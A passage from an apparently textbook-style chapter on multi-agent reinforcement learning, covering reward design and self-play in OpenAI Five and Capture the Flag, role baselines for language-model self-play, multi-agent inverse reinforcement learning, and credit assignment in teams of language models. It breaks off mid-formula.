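Many competing teams learn through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Apart from draws, every match has a winning copy and a losing copy, so the agent wins half the time whether it is a beginner or an expert, and its average reward doesn't show whether it is improving. It can still learn, because learning depends only on which actions did better than usual against the current opponent. But it may learn to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat earlier ones, and so cycle through strategies without improving overall.

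*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI handled both problems when it trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. To measure progress, the team rated the system by its results against a fixed pool of 83 reference agents. Random play has a rating of 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. An agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

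### Rewards for gold, towers and deaths

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five used a copy of the same neural network for each hero and trained the copies with PPO, the algorithm that did well in the StarCraft battles. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although all these games used only 17 of the 117 heroes.

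A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which each hero acts roughly 20,000 times. To avoid learning from a single win or loss at the end, OpenAI's developers wrote a list of rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad. Some examples are:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
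| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the total reward would otherwise be too high. Berner and colleagues modelled the list of rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that that method's guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that a hero keeps its reward for gold after spending or losing it, whereas a potential would have to fall when the gold was gone.

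Heroes become much stronger during a game, so most of the rewards come late. To keep the agents from neglecting the early game, the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes. Half an hour into a game, these rewards are worth about a fifth of their original value.

These rewards create a problem that a simple win or loss doesn't have, because both teams can earn them at once. Suppose the teams avoid each other for ten minutes and every hero earns 10 points by collecting resources. All ten heroes would have learned that peace pays, although one team still has to lose. The developers therefore subtracted the opposing team's average from each hero's reward:

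$$r_i' = r_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \text{enemies}} r_j$$

The rewards of the ten heroes now add up to zero, and ten peaceful minutes earn none of them any reward. OpenAI (2018) gave the same reason for the subtraction in a post about an earlier version, saying that it keeps the agents from finding situations in which both sides gain.

A hero can affect what its enemies earn, so the subtracted amount isn't a free term of the kind described in the first section. If a team loses an outer tower, each enemy hero gains 2.25 points, so each defender loses 2.25. Saving a tower is therefore worth as much as destroying one, without a separate reward for defence.

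### Team spirit

The subtraction sets the rewards between the teams, but not within them. If a hero receives only its own rewards, it may take gold that a teammate could use better. If all five heroes share everything, each one's reward varies with what the other four do. OpenAI mixed the two with a weight $\tau$ that it called team spirit:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the hero's own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the average over its team. Willis and colleagues used this kind of mixture to resolve social dilemmas, but here the heroes on a team already share the goal of winning. Berner and colleagues cared about the result at $\tau = 1$, where every hero receives the team average. They started with a lower $\tau$ because less sharing reduces gradient noise and gives each hero a clearer reward for learning basic skills such as fighting.

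The two-worker example shows why team spirit can't stay too low. In the bad split from the first section, each worker gets 5 points when both work, and the second gets all 6 when only the first works. With team spirit $\tau$, if the first works, the second receives 5 for working and $6-3\tau$ for resting, so it prefers to work only if $\tau$ is above 1/3. At 0.3, the value OpenAI Five started with, the second worker would still get more for resting (5.1 points) than for working (5).

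A similar calculation shows the cost of raising it. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by the same typical amount. The noise from the four teammates then grows quickly compared with the part of the reward that comes from the hero itself:

| Team spirit | Weight on the hero's own reward | Teammates' noise relative to that part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
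| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 over its ten months of training. OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment. Its team spirit started at 0.3 and began rising to 0.8 on the 13th day. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games before its developers made the planned increase to 1, so full reward sharing wasn't necessary to reach that level.

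Berner and colleagues also compared fixed values of team spirit in smaller runs covering about the first week of training. Runs with a value of 0 reached ratings below 125 fastest, while runs with a value of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. This fits the explanation that noise matters most early on. The researchers expected a value of 1 to be best later in training but didn't test it, and most of their small experiments used only one run per setting.

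### What the hand-written rewards missed

Agents trained without the rewards for events still learned, but more slowly. In one small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses. The agents reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written program, but needed far more data than agents with the full set of rewards. After watching the games, the developers thought these agents played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. In an earlier test with one hero on each side, OpenAI found that learning from the result alone took about ten times as long and produced a weaker player.

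Hand-written rewards can also contain errors that go unnoticed when the agents win. OpenAI reported that one version beat amateur teams despite a bug in its code that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. At another stage, the heroes learned to stay together in one part of the map, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources elsewhere. The developers then assigned heroes to areas and penalised them for leaving, though this showed little benefit in a later test.

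An abandoned experiment in which team spirit varied from game to game had left 128 learned numbers in the network that no longer served a purpose. When a developer replaced them with zeros, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. But the event rewards stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training hadn't found the improvement. They couldn't explain why zeros worked better than the learned values.

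### Capture the Flag: letting wins choose the rewards

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, tried to avoid setting such rewards by hand. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. A player tagged by an opponent is sent back to its own base and drops the flag if it is carrying one. Each agent saw only the pixels on its own screen, and the maps changed from game to game.

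The team with more captures after five minutes wins, and each agent acts 4,500 times in that period. An agent rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of events, such as picking up the flag or being tagged. They trained 30 agents together, each with its own network and its own weights $w_p$ for these events. Agent $p$ chose its policy $\pi_p$ to increase its internal reward, while the weights changed to increase its team's chance of winning:

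$$\text{learning: } \max_{\pi_p}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{selection: } \max_{w_p}\ P(\text{team of } p \text{ wins})$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the event that agent $p$ registers at step $t$. The training system periodically compared two agents. If one seemed likely enough to lose, it received a copy of the other's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. After a change, the agent played 1,000 games before its reward weights could change again.

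Credit assignment is much easier for selection than for learning from the match result. Selection only requires finding which agents, with their weights and settings, win more often over many matches, while learning from the result requires working out which of 4,500 actions won a match.

That still requires knowing how good each agent is when agents win in teams. Jaderberg and colleagues changed the teams from match to match and assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If $\psi_i$ is the rating of agent $i$, then

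$$P(\text{blue wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(\psi_{\text{blue}}-\psi_{\text{red}})/400}}, \qquad \psi_{\text{team}} = \sum_{i \in \text{team}} \psi_i$$

If both members of a team are rated 100 points above their opponents, the team should win about 76% of the time. Separating two teammates' contributions requires matches in which they play with different partners. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, just as VDN sums one term per agent, so it can't represent a pair that plays especially well together. Adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed one rating at 1,000.

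### Evolved rewards against the game's own points

For comparison, Jaderberg and colleagues trained other agents with the points that Quake III Arena normally awards:

| Event | Quake's points | Sign of the evolved weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | Positive |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | Positive |
| Agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | Positive |
| Agent tags another opponent | 1 | Positive |
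| Agent picks up or returns a flag | 1 | Positive |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | Negative |
| Opponent tags the agent | 0 | Negative |

An agent that trained alone against itself, with Quake's points as its reward, stopped improving below the level of strong human players. The full system, with evolved rewards and a network operating at two time scales, played well above that level. Teams of two such agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than the two-human teams they played against.

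That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the full system differed in several ways. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained one population with a standard network and Quake's points, and another with the same network but evolved rewards. They then tested the agents without opponents, with two copies of an agent collecting flags together. The first population scored 14 flags per match and the second scored 23. Adding the two time scales raised the score to 37. The increase from 14 to 23 is good evidence that the evolved rewards helped with navigation and teamwork, but the test didn't measure defence.

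Quake's points are also a weak example of a hand-written reward. They don't penalise a team for letting its opponents score, so both teams can earn more by trading captures. A defender earns 1 point for tagging an opponent that is approaching its flag, but 3 if it lets the opponent take the flag, then tags the opponent and returns the flag. Subtracting the opponents' reward, as OpenAI did, would have reduced both problems. A fairer test of evolution would compare it with hand-written rewards that included this correction.

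The researchers also set part of the evolved rewards themselves by listing the events and deciding which were good and which were bad. Training started with weights of random size. Evolution could adjust how much each event mattered but not whether it was good or bad, because changing a weight by 20% can't reverse its sign.

### What each approach can get wrong

OpenAI gradually phased out each hero's private share of its rewards but kept the rewards for events. At the end of training, with team spirit at 1, the five heroes were still learning from gold, towers and deaths as well as wins. If these rewards encourage the wrong behaviour, sharing them encourages it in the whole team. They can also fail to encourage the right behaviour. In the case of the network with the 128 zeros, the event rewards barely changed when the win rate rose.

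Selection by wins might at least have kept that network. Such selection can also change the rewards as the agents learn. Early in training, the Capture the Flag agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Defending the home base became common again around the same time.

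However, selection copies an agent's reward weights along with its network and learning settings, so poor weights can spread if the agent plays well for another reason. Different weights can also give the same total reward for the same success. An agent must pick up the flag before capturing it, so rewards of 1 for the pick-up and 6 for the capture add up to the same total, before discounting, as rewards of 3 and 4. The evolved weights therefore don't measure how much each event contributes to winning.

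Selection also favours agents that win now, against the current population. Jaderberg and colleagues list this short-term focus and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations of the method. They asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of trained agents. On one fixed map, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice by learning the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won 25% of the time.

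### One language model on both sides

More recent work uses self-play to train language models. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025), a single model plays both sides of three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. An instruction specifies which player the model is. The model receives a reward only when the game ends, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There are no teammates, but the same network has to learn from both players' opposite rewards.

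The roles may also have unequal chances of winning. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage. Suppose the first player wins 70% of the time in some game without draws. Its average reward is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, and the second player's is −0.4. A single baseline for both roles would be the average of their rewards, which is always 0 because the two rewards cancel in every game, so subtracting it changes nothing. That baseline is too low for the first player and too high for the second.

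Liu and colleagues instead keep a running average reward for each role in each game, $b_{G,p}$. The advantage for role $p$ in game $G$ is

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

In the example, this changes the advantages as follows:

| Result | Shared baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 1 | 0.6 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second player wins | 1 | 1.4 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.6 |

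With the shared baseline, training encourages most of the first player's responses and discourages most of the second player's, largely because of the side they were on. Separate baselines reduce this effect by making an expected win count for less than an unexpected one. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same separate baselines to train social agents, describes the gradients from a shared baseline as biased. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as variance, which is more accurate here because a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average gradient unchanged, as the derivation for COMA showed.

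Liu and colleagues found that without separate baselines, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 of the 400 training steps. The models increasingly left the reasoning section of their responses empty, which the researchers call "thinking collapse", and what the models had learned no longer carried over to other tasks. Noise from unequal roles may not fully explain the collapse. In the example above, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage by only 16%. The reduction would be 81% if the first player won 95% of the time, so noise is a more convincing explanation if the roles were very unequal.

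PPO's critic estimates the expected reward from the state of the game, including which heroes are playing, so OpenAI Five didn't need a separate rule to account for roles. OpenAI Five also predicted a small advantage for one side of the map, giving it a 54% chance of winning before the teams had chosen their heroes. SPIRAL has no critic, so its baselines have to account for the roles explicitly.

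With the separate baselines, training on all three games raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training it instead to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games raised the average to 39.7%. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained only 2 points from self-play. These results don't isolate the effect of the baselines from the rest of the method.

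*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one model to both set and solve tasks, with a separate advantage for each role. *GameSmith* (2026) uses synthesised games for zero-sum self-play.

Separate baselines still don't divide credit among a player's moves. SPIRAL gives all of a player's responses in a game the same advantage, so a good move in a lost game becomes less likely, just as a bad one does. The model can correct this only by playing enough games for good moves to appear more often in wins than in losses.

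## Inferring several agents' rewards from their behaviour

In every case so far, somebody knew or could choose the agents' rewards and wanted them to produce good behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead watches the agents' existing behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. The observer may want to train new agents for a changed environment, or to find out what a company's hidden payment rule encourages.

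Inferring rewards from behaviour has no unique answer even for a single agent, and the ambiguity is much worse with several. If every action always earns the same reward, all policies are equally good, so a constant reward explains any behaviour. Doubling an agent's rewards also leaves its best policy unchanged, as does potential-based shaping.

### Two workers, four explanations

Suppose an observer sees both workers work, day after day. Here are four rewards for the first worker that would explain this, with similar ones for the second:

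| Explanation | Both work | Only the first works | Only the second works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Private wage for working | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanting to do the same as the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observations imply only that neither worker would gain by resting while the other works. For the first worker, the number in the first column must therefore be at least as large as the number in the third. The other two columns can contain any numbers, because the second worker never rests.

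The explanations predict different behaviour if the second worker falls ill. The first keeps working under the team reward or the wage, but stays at home if it wants to do the same as the second. An indifferent worker might do either.

Watching the first worker on days when the second rests would rule out some of these explanations. But it wouldn't reveal the free term from the first section, which depends only on what the others do. For example, whenever the second worker works, the first worker's difference reward is 2 points below the team reward, whatever the first does. In a one-step game, an observer therefore can't tell which of the two rewards a designer trained the worker on.

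### Rewards that fit one equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set of rewards that fit an observed equilibrium, instead of picking one. Let $\pi^*$ be the observed joint policy and $V_i^R(s;\pi)$ the return that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ under the rewards $R$. The feasible set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi^*) = \big\{R : V_i^R(s;\pi^*) \ge V_i^R(s;\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\ \text{ for all } i,\ s \text{ and } \pi_i\big\}$$

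This condition requires the observed policy to be an equilibrium under the rewards, whatever the starting state. All four explanations in the table satisfy it.

For a single agent, all policies that are optimal under a given reward earn the same return. With several agents, the recovered rewards can have other equilibria that are much worse under the true rewards. Suppose the workers' true reward is the team reward, but the observer infers that they want to match each other's actions. New agents trained on the inferred reward may learn to rest together, which is also an equilibrium of the recovered game. The team then earns 0 instead of 10, although the first worker could raise this to 6 by working alone.

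Freihaut and Ramponi measure such failures by the most that any agent could gain, under the true rewards, by changing its own policy. They prove that for any method that picks a non-constant feasible reward, there is a Markov game in which this gain is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if the observer knows the equilibrium exactly. In this game, the agents' joint choice in the first state decides which of three other states they enter, so one bad choice lowers their rewards at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is about 100 times the loss per step. Because rewards are bounded, no loss could be larger by more than a constant factor.

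One remedy is to require the inferred rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game. In one of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt a stag, 1 each if both hunt hares and nothing if they choose differently. An observer who sees them hunt stags together learns only that stag is at least as good as hare when the other hunts stag. Seeing them hunt hares together would show that hare is at least as good as stag when the other hunts hare. In the third equilibrium, each hunts stag a quarter of the time. The two options are then equally good, so the gain from matching the other hunter on stag must be three times the gain from matching on hare. An observer who knew all three equilibria would know each hunter's incentives up to scale, apart from the possibility that the hunter is indifferent whatever the other does.

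But real agents usually settle on one equilibrium, and this third one is unstable, because if one hunter hunts stag slightly more often, stag becomes the better choice for the other. Computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

### Agents that sometimes choose badly

An observer can learn more from agents that occasionally take worse actions, provided they take very bad ones less often than slightly bad ones. Entropy regularisation builds this in by giving each agent a bonus for randomness, with a weight $\lambda$. In a one-step game with two agents, the first agent then chooses action $a$ with probability

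$$\mu(a) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sum_b \nu(b)\,R(a,b)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sum_b \nu(b)\,R(a',b)\big)}$$

where $\nu(b)$ is the probability that the other agent chooses $b$. If both agents choose in this way, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

With the team reward and $\lambda = 2$, the first worker works 98% of the time and the second 88%. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can invert the formula to find that working gains them about 7.8 and 4.0 points on average. The workers therefore aren't indifferent, since an indifferent worker would work only half the time. But private wages of 7.8 and 4.0 would produce the same frequencies, because these depend only on each worker's gain averaged over what the other does. To separate the two explanations, the observer needs to see the same worker with a different partner. If the first worker were replaced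 by one who worked only 10% of the time, the second would work 75% of the time under the team reward and still 88% under the private wage.

Over several steps, the average reward also depends on where the actions lead:

$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,R(s,a,b) = \lambda\log\mu(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state. Any function $V$ of the state yields a feasible average reward, which is the shaping ambiguity again. Many reward functions $R(s,a,b)$ also fit each average.

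In small test games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from quantal response behaviour introduced no new pure equilibria (those without random choice) and matched the true rewards better than rewards inferred from a single Nash equilibrium, the kind used so far. They also argue that the randomness leaves only one equilibrium, so the observer needn't work out which one the agents are playing, but this holds only if there is enough randomness. In the hunting game with $\lambda = 1$, the sole equilibrium has each hunter choosing stag about 94% of the time. With $\lambda = 1/4$, both hunters nearly always choose stag in one equilibrium, while in another each does so only about 3% of the time. An observer who knew only the rewards couldn't predict which equilibrium new agents would reach.

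### How much data, and what it can settle

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples needed to recover the feasible set for two agents with quantal response behaviour. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}$$

where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ count the states and each agent's actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the most an agent may still gain by deviating. This gain includes the bonus for randomness, so the guarantee isn't quite about the original game. The bound also assumes a simulator that can sample any joint action in any state.

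In a larger team, $|A||B|$ becomes the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The most problematic term is $\Delta_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest action, because an observer learns little from agents that hardly ever make mistakes. If the two workers become less random, with $\lambda$ falling from 2 to 1, the first worker rests about 0.03% of the time instead of 2%, and this term alone multiplies the bound by more than ten million.

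Even unlimited data from one equilibrium can't determine the whole reward, as the example of the two workers showed. In the single-agent case, observers can resolve the shaping ambiguity by watching the same agent in two environments. Freihaut and Ramponi show that a second opponent can replace the second environment, because changing the opponent also changes where an agent's actions lead. They recover the average reward up to a constant if that average is the same against both opponents. This condition is demanding, since the first worker's average reward for working can be anywhere from 6 to 10, depending on how often the second works.

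They get further by assuming that rewards separate by agent:

$$R^1(s,a,b) = R^1_A(s,a) + R^1_B(s,b)$$

A private wage has this form, but the team reward in the two-worker example doesn't, because of the 2 points that arise only when both work. If an agent faces the same opponent policy in two sufficiently different environments, $R^1_B$ enters both sets of equations in the same way and cancels. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant. Strictly, the equations determine $R^1_A$ plus the average of $R^1_B$, so an amount that depends on the state can still move from one part to the other. Freihaut and Ramponi give a stricter condition for cases where the opponent's policy also changes.

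### Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

A feasible set is hard to compute for agents that move continuously in a simulated world. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) instead use neural networks to look for one reward function per agent. Their method, MA-AIRL, makes a different assumption about the equilibrium.

Suppose the agents in a one-step game take turns revising their actions. Each picks a new action with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, given the others' current actions. After enough turns, each joint action occurs with a fixed frequency. Yu and colleagues call the resulting distribution the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, and they extend it to longer games by working backwards from the last step.

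If two workers share the team reward and have the same randomness as before, each pair of actions occurs with frequency proportional to $\exp(\text{reward}/2)$. Both work 86% of the time, only the first works 12%, only the second 1.6%, and neither 0.6%. The second worker therefore works 88% of the time when the first works, but only 73% when the first rests. An observer can use these two percentages to recover the second worker's gains from working, 4 and 2 respectively, and to rule out a private wage. In a quantal response equilibrium the workers choose independently, so the two percentages would be equal and the observer would learn only the second worker's average gain. The rewards an observer can recover therefore depend on the assumed equilibrium, although the observer can't recover the free term under either assumption.

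The full likelihood of the demonstrations is too hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues replace it with a product of each agent's action probabilities given the others' actions. Training then alternates between two networks per agent. A policy $q_i$ tries to behave like the expert, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrations:

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}, \qquad f_i = g_i(s,a_i) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

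The policy's reward is $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$, which equals $f_i - \log q_i$. When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is $D_i = 1/2$, so $f_i$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. The function $h_i$ is meant to absorb potential-based shaping, and $g_i$ is the recovered reward. In the printed algorithm, $g_i$ depends only on the state and the agent's own action. This removes the one-step free term by assumption, but it also leaves out any other effect of teammates' actions that the state doesn't show.

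### How well the recovered rewards matched

Yu and colleagues first trained experts on known rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, an imitation method that also uses a discriminator. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In another, a speaker had to guide a listener to the right landmark. The average returns were:

| Task | Expert | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL | Random play |
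|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, three landmarks | −43.2 | −47.5 | −52.8 | −391.3 |
| Speaker and listener | −12.71 | −12.73 | −12.81 | −125.83 |

Both methods copied the experts well, and the differences in the second task are far smaller than the variation between runs.

The recovered rewards matched the true rewards less closely than the learned behaviour matched the demonstrations. In a third task, an agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to keep it away. The correlation between recovered and true rewards averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL, which leaves about half of the variation in the true rewards unexplained, and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. Rank correlations averaged 0.72 and 0.54 respectively. Yu and colleagues report that MA-AIRL's rewards also matched the true ones better than MA-GAIL's did in the two cooperative tasks.

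These correlations come from situations the agents reached, and they don't test what new agents would do with the recovered rewards if the environment changed. All three tasks had two or three agents. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, criticised MA-AIRL for needing too many samples and proposed a method meant for larger groups.

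### Copying the behaviour instead

Imitation does not require knowing which rewards are right. An agent that copies the second worker only needs to know how often that worker works, whichever of the four explanations is true. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation.

MA-GAIL shows why successful imitation may reveal little about rewards. Its discriminator also approaches 1/2 everywhere, but has no separate function $f_i$ from which to recover a reward. In the task with three landmarks, the discriminator's output correlated well with the true rewards early in training, but the correlation fell sharply as the imitation improved.

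Recovered rewards become more useful when the environment changes. Freihaut and Ramponi had two agents cross a three-by-three grid to reach their goals. Behaviour cloning did better in the original grid when there were few samples, and it still did reasonably well once some upward moves failed half the time. With an obstacle in the middle, the first agent kept following its copied route and never reached its goal, while agents with recovered rewards could learn a new route. This grid has a simple equilibrium without random choices, so the test shows a use for recovered rewards but not that the earlier ambiguity is harmless in general.

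Imitation also has its own problem with several agents, because demonstrations may not show how the experts would respond if one of them deviated. Copies can then earn as much as the experts even though one agent could gain by deviating. Freihaut and Ramponi cite Tang and others (2024), who found such gains hard to eliminate unless the demonstrations cover enough situations. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies how to imitate several agents with provable efficiency.

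### Watching agents that are still learning

The methods so far assume experts that have finished learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends feasible reward sets to a demonstrator that isn't optimal. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) use the learning process itself as evidence. They try to recover a payment rule, such as a platform's hidden bonuses or a city's congestion charges, that sets each agent's payoff based on everyone's joint action. The observer sees only the actions.

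Their method assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, the scores move towards what the actions would have earned against the others' latest choices:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \alpha\,u_i\big(\cdot,\,a_{-i}(t)\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff under the payment rule. The agent then favours high-scoring actions, with $\beta$ setting how strongly, and sometimes explores at random. DIML starts with a guess at the payment rule, represented by a neural network. It calculates how the scores would have changed under that rule and how likely the observed next actions would have been. It then adjusts the rule to make those actions more likely, and repeats this over the whole record.

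The example of the two workers shows why unfinished learning can help an observer infer rewards. In the simplest case, $\alpha = 1$, so each score reflects only the last round. With $\beta = 1/2$ and no extra exploration, the second worker works with probability 88% after a day on which the first worked, and 73% after a day on which the first rested. Under a private wage, these probabilities would be equal. Early in learning, the first worker still tries both actions, so the record contains many days of each kind. Once the first worker works every day, the observer sees only the 88% and can no longer compare the two.

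An and Du prove that if agents respond in this way to a known choice by the others, the choice probabilities reveal every difference between an agent's own payoffs:

$$u_i(a,a_{-i}) - u_i(a',a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p(a \mid a_{-i})}{p(a' \mid a_{-i})}$$

For the second worker, this gives 4 and 2. An and Du can make the answer unique by requiring each agent's payoffs to sum to zero across its own actions, but this is a convention and still doesn't recover the free term. They suggest that regulators could use the method to audit platforms for fairness. Such an audit could show how strongly a rule favours one choice over another, but not whether two people receive the same total pay, unless the data also include a choice with a known payoff, such as leaving the platform.

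An and Du tested DIML on simulated learners:

| Payment rule | Agents | Actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Random neural network | 4 | 5 |
| Congestion tolls, or subsidies for a public good | 3 | 7 |
| Random network that depends on how many agents choose each action | 40 to 300 | 10 to 40 |

They measured the error in the payoff differences and how well the recovered rule predicted behaviour after the agents' way of learning changed. With four agents, DIML had lower errors on both than a method that fitted a separate number to every entry in the payoff table. For tolls and subsidies, a method that already knew the form of the rule did best, with almost no error in the payoff differences, and DIML came fairly close. In the large groups, DIML's errors in the payoff differences stayed very small, but its predictions of joint behaviour got worse as the groups grew.

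All of these results depend on knowing how the agents learn. By the formula above, if we assume a $\beta$ half its true value, every inferred payoff difference doubles. DIML predicted poorly in every environment where An and Du gave it the wrong learning settings. The assumption that agents know what their untried actions would have earned is also strong, since an ordinary independent learner sees only the reward for the action it took.

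## Training teams of language models on one shared outcome

Developers who train teams of language models start from a known reward, but the whole team usually shares it. One model might plan and another carry out the plan, or an orchestrator might split a task among sub-agents that it starts as needed. The models communicate by sending each other text. On a maths problem, a program returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and developers have to use this single score to train the models on every message that led to the answer.

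Unlike the agents in the StarCraft battles, language models in a team usually act in turn, so each message becomes part of what later agents read, and an early mistake can spread. Each action is also a whole message instead of one of a dozen moves, so a learning rule can only sample a few alternatives, whereas COMA goes through all of them.

### One score for every message

Most of the methods in this section build on group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the checker gives them scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

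$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

A PPO-style clipped update then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. GRPO doesn't need a critic because the other answers to the same question provide the baseline.

The simplest way to extend this to a team is to run the whole team $G$ times on each question and give every message in a run the same advantage. Suppose a planner and a solver try one problem four times:

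| Plan | What the solver does | Score | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Follows it correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | −1 |
| Flawed | Follows it | 0 | −1 |
| Flawed | Ignores it and solves the problem | 1 | 1 |

The update encourages one sound plan and one flawed plan and discourages the other two, so the planner learns nothing from these four runs about which plans are better. If sound plans succeed more often overall, more runs will show it, so this is the same noise problem described in the first section. But more runs take a lot of computation here, because each one may require generating thousands of words.

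### A teammate that writes nothing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one of two language-model agents can become lazy, as the footballer did in the 2017 paper on value decomposition. They studied ReMA, in which a "meta-thinking" agent decides what to do next and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The agents take turns, and both are the same network with different instructions. Every turn is given the advantage calculated from the final answer.

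In one example, the team has to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent notices that L appears twice but misses the second E, so it calculates 2,520 itself instead of the correct answer, 1,260. The reasoning agent replies with a blank message, then copies 2,520 when the meta-thinking agent declares the problem finished.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the network's attention to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change suggests the message contributed little. This measure can underrate a message that correctly confirms a result, since nothing needs to change after it. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's effect rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

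Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Instructing the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less effect than before training.

### Did the turn count cause it?

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training objective. ReMA divides each run's contribution by its number of turns $T$, so that long runs don't dominate the update. The push on the message at turn $t$ is therefore

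$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

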